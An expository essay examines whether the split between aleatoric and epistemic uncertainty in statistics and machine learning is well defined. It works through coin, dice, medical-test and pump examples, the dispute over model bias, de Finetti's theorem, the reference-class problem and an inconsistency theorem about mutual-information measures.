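# Whether the Split Between Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty Is Well Defined

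## The two kinds of uncertainty and how they are represented

Statisticians, engineers and machine-learning researchers commonly sort the uncertainty in a prediction into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is the part they attribute to chance, and it would remain even if the forecaster knew the exact probability of every outcome. Epistemic uncertainty is the part they attribute to the forecaster's lack of knowledge, which includes not knowing those probabilities.

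Someone about to toss a fair coin faces the aleatoric kind. For the epistemic kind, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, offer a question: does the Swahili word "kichwa" mean head or tail? A person with no Swahili may be exactly as unsure about the word as about the coin, and the two possible answers are the same. But a dictionary settles the question about the word. (It means head.)

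Most real predictions involve both kinds of uncertainty. A weather forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can give 20% as a best estimate based on little data. Writers on the subject usually add to the definitions that aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible and epistemic uncertainty is reducible. But where an uncertainty comes from is a different question from whether anyone can get rid of it, and much of the dispute over the split arises from this difference.

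### From games of chance to neural networks

The division is about as old as the mathematics of probability. Suárez, in *Philosophy of Probability and Statistical Modelling*, follows the philosopher Ian Hacking in dating the modern concept to around 1660. From the beginning, "probability" meant both a degree of belief and a tendency in things themselves to produce certain outcomes. Hacking called the concept Janus-faced and named its two sides "epistemological" and "aleatoric", from the Latin for dice.

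Understanding Uncertainty's *Two faces of probability*, a page from a Cambridge statistics programme, illustrates the two kinds of uncertainty with a die. Before the throw, the uncertainty seems to belong to the die. Once someone has thrown the die and covered it, the result is fixed and only the onlooker's ignorance is left, though most people would still give a six one chance in six. The page also retells a puzzle from Laplace, which asks for the probability of heads when you know a coin is biased but not which way. If probability is a degree of belief, the answer is 1/2, since you have no reason to favour either side. If it is a property of the coin, the answer is unknown, but it is definitely not 1/2.

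Engineers gave the two words their practical use. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, trace the proposal to divide total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts back to risk analysis, particularly a 1996 paper by Stephen Hora, who already warned that a clean separation is often impossible. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, gave engineers a working rule. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory (the engineers' usual spelling) if not. Because the rule depends on what the modeller expects to be able to do, two competent engineers with different budgets could label the same uncertainty differently and both be right.

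Researchers in reliability analysis still use the split. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, stress that the two kinds often coexist and interact. For example, the wind loading a building varies by chance, but engineers estimate its long-run statistics from historical records. As Li and colleagues put it, the engineers' models of the aleatory part are therefore themselves epistemic and improve as the records grow.

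Machine learning researchers adopted the terms in the 2010s. Hüllermeier and Waegeman credit a 2014 paper by Robin Senge and colleagues, on medical decision-making, with bringing the distinction into the field explicitly. The meaning of "knowledge" narrowed in the process. Hora had counted expert judgement, additional variables and the right choice of model among the things a modeller might come to know. Deep neural networks are so flexible that researchers tend to assume the network can represent the truth. Gruber and colleagues point out that this leaves only the right parameters to learn, which more training data should supply.

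### Kendall and Gal's definition

*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) uses this narrower reading, describing epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) calls this the most-cited definitional sentence in the deep-learning literature on uncertainty. For Kendall and Gal, aleatoric uncertainty is noise inherent in the observations, such as sensor noise or motion noise, which more data cannot remove.

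Their two vision tasks were estimating how far away each pixel of an image is and labelling each pixel by the object it belongs to. A depth estimate from a photograph of a featureless wall should have high aleatoric uncertainty, because the image contains little information about distance. In the labelling task, their network's aleatoric estimate was higher at the edges of objects and for distant objects. In one case the network missed a footpath entirely, and its epistemic estimate there was high but its aleatoric estimate was not.

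Kendall and Gal concluded that modeling aleatoric uncertainty is most useful with the large data sets common in vision, because these already remove most epistemic uncertainty. They also concluded that only epistemic uncertainty reveals when an input is unlike anything in the training data. Both conclusions are plausible. But if a network trained on a huge data set can still have high epistemic uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs, then "enough data" has to mean enough data of the right sort, which the definition doesn't specify.

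In a July 2026 survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg still give nearly the same definition, with epistemic uncertainty reducible "in principle". They also warn that the usual numerical split of a prediction's uncertainty is a modelling convention, not a property of the data.

### The vocabulary, and three coins

An *outcome* is what the learner, which may be a person or a program, is trying to predict, such as heads on the next coin toss. *Parameters* are the quantities that fix the probabilities of the outcomes. A coin has one parameter, its chance of landing heads, which is called its bias. A neural network may have millions, which are the weights on its internal connections.

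A *first-order distribution* is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as 70% heads and 30% tails. A *second-order distribution* is a probability distribution over first-order distributions, such as the belief that a coin's bias is probably near 0.7 but could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. The learner's belief about a parameter, such as this bias, is called its *prior* before it sees data and its *posterior* afterwards. The learner computes the posterior using Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each parameter value by the probability that value gave to the observed data, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

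*Entropy* measures how unpredictable an outcome is. It is the average of the negative logarithm of each possible outcome's probability, weighted by that probability. The unit is the bit for base-2 logarithms and the nat for natural logarithms. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, or about 0.693 nats. A toss that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a toss whose outcome is certain has zero.

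An *ensemble* is a set of models trained separately for the same task, often from different random starting points. Nobody can compute the exact posterior over the weights of a large network, so researchers commonly use the disagreement within an ensemble as a substitute. Kendall and Gal used a method that needs less computation. They ran one network many times, randomly switching off some of its connections on each run, and measured how much the answers varied.

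Three coins show what a second-order distribution adds. In each case the learner has to predict the next toss.

- Coin A is fair, and the learner knows it.
- Coin B has an unknown bias, and the learner regards every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.
- Coin C has either two heads or two tails, and the learner gives each possibility a probability of 1/2.

The learner predicts the next toss by averaging the bias over its second-order distribution. For all three coins, the average is 1/2 and the entropy of the next toss is one bit. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use the first two coins to show that averaging erases the difference between knowing that a coin is fair and knowing nothing about it. They cite the statistician Ronald Fisher, who called these "two quite different states of knowledge".

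The difference appears as soon as someone tosses the coins.

| | Coin A | Coin B | Coin C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about the bias | certainly 1/2 | anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | 0 or 1, equally likely |
| Probability of heads on the next toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The same, after one toss has landed heads | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Number of heads to expect in 100 tosses | usually 40 to 60 | any number from 0 to 100, equally likely | 0 or 100 |

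After one head, the learner knows coin C's bias for certain but has learned nothing new about coin A. For coin B, Bayes' rule weights each possible bias in proportion to its value, which shifts belief towards higher biases and raises the average to 2/3. In general, after *h* heads in *n* tosses of coin B, the probability of heads on the next toss is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

Suppose that coin B then lands heads 50 times in 100. The formula still gives 1/2 (51/102), but the standard deviation of the learner's belief about the bias has fallen from about 0.29 to about 0.05. The learner's uncertainty about coin B is now nearly the same as its uncertainty about coin A, though the prediction alone doesn't show this change.

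On the ordinary definitions, the uncertainty about coin A is all aleatoric. The uncertainty about coin C is all epistemic, since the outcome is already settled and the learner doesn't know what it is. The uncertainty about coin B is a mix of the two.

### Why anyone wants the split

Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesians often argue that a decision needs only the final probability, so the source of the uncertainty is irrelevant. For example, if the learner has to bet on the next toss now, a bet on any of the three coins is worth the same to it. The argument seems correct for a single forced choice. The case for separating the two kinds of uncertainty rests on situations where the learner has more options than that.

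The distinction matters when a learner can collect more data. Suppose the learner wins a dollar for calling the next toss correctly and can pay to see one test toss first. Without the test, it wins half the time with any of the coins. With the test, it still wins half the time with coin A, so the test is worth nothing. It wins two times in three with coin B, which makes the test worth about 17 cents, and always with coin C, which makes it worth 50 cents. Active learning applies the same reasoning on a larger scale, with an algorithm choosing which examples are worth paying a person to label. Gruber and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Vu-Linh Nguyen and others in which labelling the examples with high epistemic uncertainty worked better than labelling examples chosen at random or by total entropy, while adding examples with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help.

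Another way to represent uncertainty is to let a classifier decline to answer. Some classifiers return a set of labels instead of just one. In the designs that Hüllermeier and Waegeman review, an empty set means that the input resembles nothing in the training data, and a set of several labels means that the input lies where known classes overlap. A doctor would want to know which had happened, because a patient who seems to have one of two known diseases needs a different next step from a patient unlike any in the records.

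Separating the two kinds of uncertainty also matters for caution. Kendall and Gal describe a fatal crash in May 2016, in which a driver-assistance system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They suggest that a system able to assign high uncertainty to that reading might have avoided the crash. The coins show that ignorance can be dangerous even to someone who cannot reduce it. A person who commits in advance to 100 one-dollar bets on heads will probably end up within twenty dollars of where they started with coin A, but will win or lose the full hundred with coin C. This is because an error from ignorance can repeat on every toss, while independent chance errors tend to cancel. Some designers therefore add a penalty for epistemic uncertainty to an agent's predicted costs.

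Even so, the label may not matter in a given case. A report on nuclear risk analysis by PNNL, a United States national laboratory, notes the view that an ambiguous label is unimportant if it does not change the insights relevant to a decision. The report aims to check how much a study's findings change when its uncertainties are relabelled, which would be a sensible test elsewhere too.

### Four questions

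People who say that a system "knows what it doesn't know" are usually making several claims, and one can be false even if the others are true. Young distinguishes the definition of epistemic uncertainty, the formula researchers use to measure it, and the ensembles they use to estimate it. We can add a fourth question, which is how an agent uses the estimate.

The concept may not be definite, because whether the uncertainty "would remain" seems to depend on what the learner may measure, which models it may consider and which data it may collect. For example, someone who measured the force and angle of coin A's toss precisely enough could predict how it would land, although the toss looked like a clear case of chance. Gruber and colleagues make the same observation about dice.

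People who agree on what epistemic uncertainty is may still disagree about how much of it there is. The variance of the learner's belief about the bias is 1/12 for coin B and 1/4 for coin C, so by this measure the learner is more ignorant about C. But the uniform belief about coin B is the usual way to represent knowing nothing, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman consider it a defect of variance that the uniform distribution doesn't maximise it. The standard measure is based on entropy instead, and it also has critics.

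Training data contain heads and tails, but not the coins' biases or correct second-order beliefs for a learner to copy. A score that compares the forecast "heads, 1/2" with a single toss is the same for all three coins, so it is unclear what would train a learner to report its beliefs about which coin it has. Ensembles might solve this problem if their members disagree where the learner lacks knowledge and agree elsewhere. Gillis and Trappenberg separate the method that produces a set of predictions from the measure that summarises them. Either could cause a bad experimental result, so testing ensembles takes some care.

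Even a perfect estimate of a learner's own ignorance would not determine what the learner should do about it. For example, Coin C was the coin most worth paying to test, but it was also the worst of the three to bet on a hundred times.

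## Irreducible relative to what: features, model class and the idea of chance

Most of the standard examples of aleatoric uncertainty are not irreducible in the absolute sense that many writers read into the usual definition. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026), a review for risk analysts, describes aleatoric uncertainty as what remains "even under perfect knowledge", because intrinsic randomness governs the outcome. On this view, more data can improve the estimate of a probability but cannot reduce the variability itself.

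### Coins, dice and random number generators

Anyone who measures a coin toss precisely enough can predict it, and Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, conclude that the uncertainty then turns from aleatoric into epistemic. *Quantum Random Number Generators* (2026) extends this reasoning to all of classical physics, where randomness reflects incomplete knowledge of a system too complex to track. On that account, only quantum mechanics leaves the outcome open even when the state is completely known. If "irreducible" means irreducible by anyone with any knowledge, then only quantum events have aleatoric uncertainty, and most of what engineers and machine learning researchers call aleatoric is misnamed.

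A die might have real chances even in a deterministic world. Shen (2009), in *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability*, considers an unevenly weighted die. Each combination of starting position and velocity leads to one face, so the set of possible throws divides into six parts, which are very finely mixed because a tiny change in the throw changes the result. If probability is spread smoothly over a small region of similar throws, the probability of each face hardly depends on the exact shape of the distribution. Shen thinks this could become a rigorous theorem, though probably a difficult one.

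If he is right, the die's probabilities are not just one person's opinion, since everyone who lacks fine control over the throw faces the same odds. But they are still relative to that lack of control, and would be different for a machine that could throw the die precisely enough.

A pseudo-random number generator is a harder case. It stretches a short string of bits, called the seed, into a much longer string that looks random. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes the one in JAX, a machine learning library, which deterministically encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key.

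In Shen's illustration, a generator turns a seed of 1,000 bits into an output of ten billion bits. A simple, fast program that reads a ten-billion-bit string and outputs yes or no will output yes for some fraction of all possible strings, and for some fraction of the strings the generator can produce. In a good generator, these two fractions are almost equal for every such program, so no fast test can distinguish the output from real coin tosses. (The proof that such generators exist rests on an assumption that most experts believe but nobody has proved.) However, anyone who knows the seed can predict every bit.

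By the definition, uncertainty about the next bit is epistemic, because the observer doesn't know the seed. Yet an observer with an ordinary computer could see a billion bits and still only guess the next one. An observer with unlimited computing power could try every seed, and after a little more than 1,000 bits would usually find only one that fits and could then predict the rest. So reducibility depends on computing power, which the usual definitions leave out, as well as on information. Shen adds that the whole world might work this way, with simple laws and a starting state that a few thousand bits could describe, and that observers with our limits would never find out.

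Some modellers use a weaker definition. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) classes uncertainty as aleatory when it can be represented "but still not feasibly reduced", and concedes that such uncertainty is often "epistemic or practical in disguise". This definition fits what modellers do, but like the engineers' working rule, it makes the label depend on what the modeller can feasibly reduce.

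### Adding a feature

In machine learning, *features* are the measurements that describe each case to the learner. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example with two classes that overlap when the learner has only one feature. Even a perfect learner could not tell the classes apart in the region of overlap, so the uncertainty there is aleatoric. Adding a second feature separates the classes completely, which removes the aleatoric uncertainty without changing the cases themselves.

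To put numbers on a case like this, suppose that half of the patients with a certain symptom have a disease. A blood test comes back positive for half of these patients. Of those who test positive, 90% have the disease, and of the others, 10% do. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for a doctor who knows only the symptom and 0.09 for a doctor who also knows the test result. Gruber and colleagues give the general identity:

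Var(*Y* | *x*) = E[Var(*Y* | *x*, *Z*)] + E[(E[*Y* | *x*, *Z*] − E[*Y* | *x*])²]

Here *Y* is the outcome, *x* stands for the features the learner has, *Z* is the feature it lacks, and E is an average. The last term is the average squared gap between the disease rate in each test group and the overall rate. The gap is 0.4 for both groups, so the identity becomes 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16. Gruber and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as the left-hand side. By that definition, the 0.16 counts as chance only until someone records the blood test.

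Adding a feature cannot raise this variance on average, but Gruber and colleagues show that it can raise the variance for particular cases. Suppose instead that 10% of the patients carry a genetic marker, and that 50% of carriers and 5% of non-carriers are ill. The overall rate of illness is 9.5%, which gives a variance of about 0.086, but the variance among carriers is 0.25. A model without the marker will therefore be far too confident that a carrier is healthy.

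New features also tend to raise epistemic uncertainty, because the learner has more to learn from the same number of cases. In *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning*, Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani (2024) attribute this to the empty space an extra dimension creates. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 possible kinds of patient, so a hospital with 100 records has no examples of at least 924 of them.

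Hüllermeier and Waegeman state as a general rule that adding features reduces aleatoric uncertainty and increases epistemic uncertainty. This is a little too strong, since a feature unrelated to the outcome increases epistemic uncertainty without reducing aleatoric uncertainty. Their broader conclusion is more convincing. They argue that the split is relative to a setting, which they define by the possible inputs, the possible outcomes, the models the learner considers and the probability distribution that generates the data.

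### Asking the user a question

The argument that the answer changes only because a new feature creates a new problem is harder to make for a chatbot. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Georgia, and the chatbot gives a probability of 1/2 to Tbilisi (the country's capital) and 1/2 to Atlanta (the American state's). Its uncertainty is one bit. More training would not reduce this uncertainty, because the chatbot has already learned both capitals, but asking which Georgia the user means could.

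*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, an article from the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR, uses chatbots as an example because they can gather more information without changing the setting. A chatbot's possible inputs are all the strings of text up to some length, and a follow-up question only leads to a longer string from the same set. If you hold the conversation fixed at its present point, the uncertainty looks aleatoric because no chatbot could do better, but it looks epistemic if you let the conversation continue, because the chatbot can then remove the uncertainty.

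Researchers have classified this uncertainty both ways. In a 2024 paper, Hou and others measured how far the entropy of a chatbot's answer falls, on average, when it receives a clarification. For the Georgia question, the entropy falls by the full bit. They called this quantity aleatoric because the ambiguity lies in the question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that one cannot call an uncertainty irreducible and also propose to reduce it by asking the user. They call an uncertainty epistemic if some available experiment would reduce it, and asking the user a question counts as an experiment.

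Both groups compute the same number and recommend the same action, so up to this point they disagree only about a word. The disagreement has practical consequences when a designer bases a rule on that word. For example, an engineer who buys more training data whenever epistemic uncertainty is high would waste money on the Georgia question.

### The modeller's choice

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen had already dealt with a similar case from engineering in 2009. The ICLR Blogposts article applies their argument to the chatbot, whose uncertainty is epistemic while it can still ask questions and becomes aleatoric when it decides to stop. If it then thinks of another question, the uncertainty becomes epistemic again. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen conclude that the label is the modeller's choice and shows other people which uncertainties the modeller intends to reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote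 them as saying that the two concepts are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis", so the same uncertainty may be aleatoric in one model and epistemic in another.

Sometimes even the model doesn't determine whether an uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. In the nuclear safety study that PNNL examined, the simulation was deterministic, and so were nearly all its inputs. The analysts were unsure of some input values, but nothing in the simulation's structure classified that uncertainty as chance or ignorance. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) leaves the classification to the analyst by defining aleatoric uncertainty as variability that "the analyst represents as irreducible within the present analysis".

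Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn against carelessly labelling uncertainty as epistemic or aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on each other, and a modeller who mistakes it for aleatoric uncertainty may overlook the dependence.

Suppose a plant has two pumps from the same batch and floods only if both fail. The engineer thinks the batch is equally likely to be good, in which case the pumps never fail, or bad, in which case each fails independently with probability 20%. Each pump then has a 10% chance of failing. If the engineer treats the failures as independent overall, each with a 10% chance, the estimated risk of a flood is 1%. But both pumps share the unknown quality of the batch, so the correct figure is half of 20% × 20%, or 2%. The engineer can call the uncertainty about the batch aleatoric or epistemic, as long as the model includes the fact that both pumps depend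 on the batch's quality. The question in the title of *Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?* therefore has a fairly clear answer. The choice matters because it affects which events the model treats as sharing an unknown cause.

### Error that no straight line can remove

A learner's *model class* is the set of models it can choose from. What should we call the error that remains when the truth lies outside that set?

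Suppose that an outcome *y* always equals *x*², that *x* is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and that a learner can fit only straight lines. With unlimited data, the best line is flat, at *y* = 1/3, and its average squared error is 4/45, or about 0.089. A learner that assumes a straight line plus random noise will estimate noise with a standard deviation of about 0.3, even though *x* determines *y* exactly. Statisticians call this kind of leftover error *model bias*.

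The ICLR Blogposts article describes a dispute over whether this error is aleatoric or epistemic. One camp defines aleatoric uncertainty as the risk that remains for the best model in the class after infinite data. More data won't make a straight line fit a curve, so this camp counts the 0.089 as aleatoric. Some of its members reach the same conclusion from an axiom that all epistemic uncertainty must vanish as the sample size goes to infinity. The other camp, which includes Hüllermeier and Waegeman as well as Gruber and colleagues, counts the error as epistemic because a richer class, such as one that includes parabolas, would remove it.

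Gruber and colleagues write the expected squared error of a prediction at a given *x* as a sum of three terms:

- the variance of the outcome at that *x*, which no model can change
- the variance of the prediction from one training set to another, which more data normally reduces
- the square of the model's bias, which a richer class can reduce.

In the parabola example with unlimited data, only the bias remains. A two-way split has no separate category for bias, so each camp classifies it as epistemic or aleatoric according to its own definition. The simplest solution is to report all three terms when possible.

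If we have to choose, the epistemic label fits the ordinary meaning of the words better. It would be odd to attribute the outcomes of a process with no randomness to chance just because the learner considered only straight lines. But as the data accumulate, the learner's posterior settles on the flat line, so a measure of epistemic uncertainty computed from that posterior falls to zero while the predictions stay wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that model uncertainty is very hard to capture, since the learner would need beliefs about which model class is right, and they doubt this is feasible in practice. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* gives doubt about the variables, categories and model class a separate name, "ontological" uncertainty, because an analysis that takes them for granted cannot detect it.

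The usual response is to assume, as mentioned earlier, that a deep neural network is flexible enough to represent the truth. Hüllermeier and Waegeman think model uncertainty then "essentially disappears", given the other assumptions about the setting. Gruber and colleagues reply that this requires every relevant feature to be present and measured without error. In the medical example, even a perfectly flexible model can't recover the 0.16 if nobody recorded the blood test.

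The flexibility of the model class also affects how uncertain the learner is. In an example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, a learner has to find a rectangle that contains all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. If the rectangle's sides must be parallel to the axes, the data determine the labels of two out of three new points, but if the rectangle may tilt, the same data determine none of them. The learner with the narrower class is more certain only because it assumed more at the start.

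### Nine definitions

The ICLR Blogposts article lists nine schools of thought. Four of them define epistemic uncertainty:

- the number of models that the learner still considers a fit for the data
- the amount by which those models disagree about the outcome
- the distance of the input from the training examples
- whatever remains after subtracting aleatoric uncertainty from the total.

The subtraction makes the estimates depend on each other. If the total is right and the aleatoric estimate is too high, the epistemic estimate must be too low by the same amount.

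Two more schools define aleatoric uncertainty, and they take opposite sides in the dispute over model bias. The other three abandon a fixed boundary. One treats the words as labels for what a practitioner plans to reduce, another sorts uncertainties by their causes, and the third sorts them by the task the estimate must serve. The article recommends keeping "aleatoric" and "epistemic" as loose umbrella terms and stating exactly what one means.

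That is sensible advice, but the list makes the field look more confused than it is. Some of these conflicts arise because people hold different things fixed, and disappear once everyone says what they are holding fixed. The model-bias dispute is mostly of this kind. Other conflicts persist even in a fixed setting, because people can still disagree about how to measure each kind of uncertainty. For example, the learner's ignorance about coin C, which has either two heads or two tails, is close to minimal if you count the models that remain but maximal if you measure how much they disagree.

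### De Finetti's theorem

The best defence of the split, which doesn't require chance to be real, comes from a theorem that Bruno de Finetti proved around 1930. De Finetti was an Italian mathematician who thought that all probabilities are degrees of belief.

Imagine a learner that has beliefs about sequences of coin tosses but no concept of a coin's bias. A sequence is *exchangeable* for this learner if the order of the results makes no difference to their probability. For example, heads-heads-tails has to be exactly as likely as tails-heads-heads, and the same must hold for sequences of every length. De Finetti proved that if an endless sequence is exchangeable for the learner, its beliefs are identical to those of someone who thinks that the coin has a fixed but unknown bias and that the tosses are otherwise independent. In symbols, the probability of any particular sequence with *h* heads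 in *n* tosses is

∫ *θ*^*h* (1 − *θ*)^(*n* − *h*) d*μ*(*θ*)

where *θ* runs from 0 to 1. The quantity *θ* is the long-run fraction of heads, and *μ* is the learner's distribution over that fraction. The learner's beliefs about the tosses determine *μ* uniquely.

The three coins from the previous section all have a 1/2 probability of heads on any single toss, but different probabilities for the outcomes of a pair of tosses.

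| | Two heads | Heads, then tails | Tails, then heads | Two tails | Distribution *μ* over the long-run fraction of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin A | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | certainly 1/2 |
| Coin B | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | uniform from 0 to 1 |
| Coin C | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 or 1, equally likely |

Within such a sequence, both parts of the split have exact meanings. The epistemic part is the learner's uncertainty about the long-run fraction, which *μ* describes. The aleatoric part is the uncertainty about the next toss that would remain if the learner knew that fraction. This remainder is irreducible in a precise sense, because a learner that knew the fraction would regard the tosses as independent, and seeing any number of other tosses from the sequence would not help it predict the next one.

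This version is compatible with determinism. A learner that doesn't know the seed may treat the output of a pseudo-random generator as an endless sequence of fair coin tosses, and its uncertainty about the next bit is then entirely aleatoric relative to that sequence. The theorem also applies to the pumps from the batch, which for the engineer form an exchangeable sequence with a long-run failure rate of either 0 or 20%. Averaging those two rates, weighted by the engineer's probability for each, gives the correct 2%.

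The theorem holds exactly only for infinite sequences. If two balls are drawn without replacement from a bag containing one red ball and one black ball, red-then-black is as likely as black-then-red, so the draws are exchangeable. But any mixture of fixed biases gives some probability to drawing two balls of the same colour, which is impossible here. The theorem is approximately true for a short stretch of a long exchangeable sequence.

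Exchangeability is also a judgement the learner has to make. Hüllermeier and Waegeman consider a case where someone may swap the coin for another between tosses. The order of the results might then carry information, and a learner that thinks so can no longer describe its ignorance as uncertainty about one fixed bias.

### One event in many sequences

The defence works for a sequence, but people usually want to know about a single event, and every event belongs to many sequences. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

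A patient has the symptom from the earlier example and a positive blood test. She belongs to the sequence of all patients with the symptom, half of whom have the disease. She also belongs to the sequence of patients with both the symptom and a positive test, 90% of whom have the disease. A doctor could treat either sequence as exchangeable by ignoring whatever else distinguishes its members, and de Finetti's theorem would give an exact split for each. The splits would differ, and the theorem offers no way to choose between them.

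Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that a patient cares about the reliability of a test in her own case, not on average. This favours the narrower sequence. But if the doctor keeps adding facts about her, the sequence will eventually contain only her. If the world is deterministic, a complete enough description would settle whether she is ill, so all of the doctor's uncertainty would be epistemic.

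A natural compromise is to use the narrowest sequence for which there is enough data. Doctors and insurers do something like this, and it is probably the right policy, but it is a circular way to define the split. Aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be the part that more data cannot change, but under this rule it would depend partly on how much data there is, and the boundary between chance and ignorance would move whenever more records arrived.

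Many machine learning problems don't have even one obvious sequence. A network may give a photograph a 70% probability of showing a cat, but nobody will take exactly that photograph again. The network can learn from other photographs only because its model class treats some of them as similar. Checking the 70% raises the same difficulty. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* notes that analysts compute calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, against a reference class they have chosen. Choosing features, a model class or a sequence means deciding which cases to treat as alike.

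### The versions that survive

The absolute version of the split holds only for quantum events, if at all. The relative versions are easier to defend, and three of them are well defined.

If we fix the features and the population the cases come from, we can define aleatoric uncertainty as the spread of outcomes among cases with the same features. This spread has a true value, which is zero for the parabola, even if the learner estimates it badly.

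If we also fix the model class, we can define aleatoric uncertainty as the error of the best model in the class. A learner can estimate this more easily because it doesn't have to consider models outside the class. For straight lines fitted to the parabola, this error is 0.089, so "chance" under this definition includes the shortcomings of the class.

For a fixed sequence that the learner regards as exchangeable, de Finetti's theorem splits the learner's own beliefs exactly into epistemic and aleatoric parts. This split does not assume a true probability, but two learners with different beliefs about the same sequence will get different splits.

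None of these versions supports calling an uncertainty aleatoric without qualification. Suppose two cars are driving through the same fog, one with a camera and the other with a camera and radar. The aleatoric uncertainty about the road ahead may correctly be lower for the car with radar, so it can't be a property of the road alone. Even when two cars have the same sensors and model class, their engineers may disagree about what is reducible, because they may have different ways of collecting more data.

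## Reducible by which data

Young argues against the usual definition with an example in which the uncertainty is plainly ignorance, yet no amount of further training data reduces it. The inputs fall into two regions, 0 and 1. In region 0, each label is a fair coin toss. In region 1, every label equals a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and never changes. All the training data come from region 0, and the learner has to predict a label in region 1.

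This is like tossing the fair coin A to learn whether coin C has two heads or two tails. No number of tosses of coin A would help, but one toss of coin C would show which it is.

### The calculation

Suppose the learner has seen *n* labels from region 0. Any particular sequence of *n* fair tosses has probability (1/2)^*n*, whether the hidden bit is 0 or 1. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the learner's prior unchanged, and each value of the bit still has a probability of 1/2, however large *n* is.

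Researchers usually measure the two kinds of uncertainty with an identity called the *entropy split*:

H(*Y* | *D*) = H(*Y* | *J*, *D*) + I(*J*; *Y* | *D*)

Here *Y* is the label to predict, *D* is the data and *J* is the hidden bit, or more generally the unknown parameters. The left-hand side is the entropy of the learner's prediction. H(*Y* | *J*, *D*) is the average entropy that would remain if the learner also knew *J*, and researchers interpret it as aleatoric uncertainty. The *mutual information* I(*J*; *Y* | *D*) is the average drop in the label's entropy from learning *J*, and researchers interpret it as epistemic uncertainty.

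In Young's example, the learner predicts each label with probability 1/2, so the entropy is log 2, or 0.693 nats. A learner that knew the hidden bit would also know the label, so the aleatoric term is zero and the mutual information is the full log 2.

| Data the learner has seen | Entropy of the prediction | Aleatoric term | Mutual-information term |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
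| A million labels from region 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| The same, plus one label from region 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are less extreme if each label in region 1 matches the hidden bit only 90% of the time. Knowing the bit then leaves 0.325 nats of entropy in the label, so the mutual information starts at 0.368. Labels from region 0 still have no effect on it. One label from region 1 lowers it to 0.146, and Young proves a bound that puts the average after ten such labels at 0.006 at most.

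### The inconsistency theorem

Young uses the example without noise to show that two common commitments contradict each other:

- **The measure.** Epistemic uncertainty equals the mutual-information term.
- **The definition.** Epistemic uncertainty is the part that vanishes with more training data.

The proof also has to assume that any uncertainty that isn't epistemic is aleatoric. The log 2 in the example is all epistemic according to the measure, which puts the aleatoric part at zero. But the log 2 never vanishes, so by the definition it isn't epistemic and must be aleatoric, which contradicts the measure.

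Giving up the definition seems much better than giving up the measure. It means accepting that some epistemic uncertainty survives unlimited training data, but giving up the measure means classifying as chance an uncertainty that one observation would remove, even though the hidden bit is as much a matter of fact as the meaning of a Swahili word. Young grants that earlier work, including the ICLR Blogposts article, had already made the conceptual point informally, and claims credit only for the proof and the results that follow from it.

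### Acquisition classes

Young's own solution is to specify which data one means. An *acquisition plan* is a policy for collecting further observations, in which the choice of each observation may depend on earlier results. An *acquisition class* is a set of such plans that includes the plan of collecting nothing. The irreducible epistemic uncertainty relative to a class is the lowest expected mutual information that any plan in the class can reach with any budget. Adding plans to a class cannot raise this value.

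"More training data" is the class of plans that draw further examples from the same distribution as before. Comparing this class with a richer one gives a three-way division:

- *aleatoric* uncertainty, which remains even when the learner knows *J*
- *sample-reducible* epistemic uncertainty, which more of the same data would remove
- *mechanism-reducible* epistemic uncertainty, which the learner can remove only by getting data from somewhere else.

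If researchers have tested a drug only in a small trial of adults, doctors may be unsure how well it works in adults, and a larger trial would help. Doctors may also be unsure whether children's bodies process the drug differently. For that they need a trial with children, and even a small one may help more than adding thousands of adults. Young objects on practical grounds that a single number for epistemic uncertainty doesn't distinguish a need for more of the same data from a need for different data.

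The three parts add up to the total only if the richer class can remove all of the epistemic uncertainty. If nobody can ever observe region 1, the log 2 remains as a fourth part, which is epistemic but which no obtainable data can remove. Uncertainty about the outcome of an unrecorded coin toss from a century ago may be of this kind.

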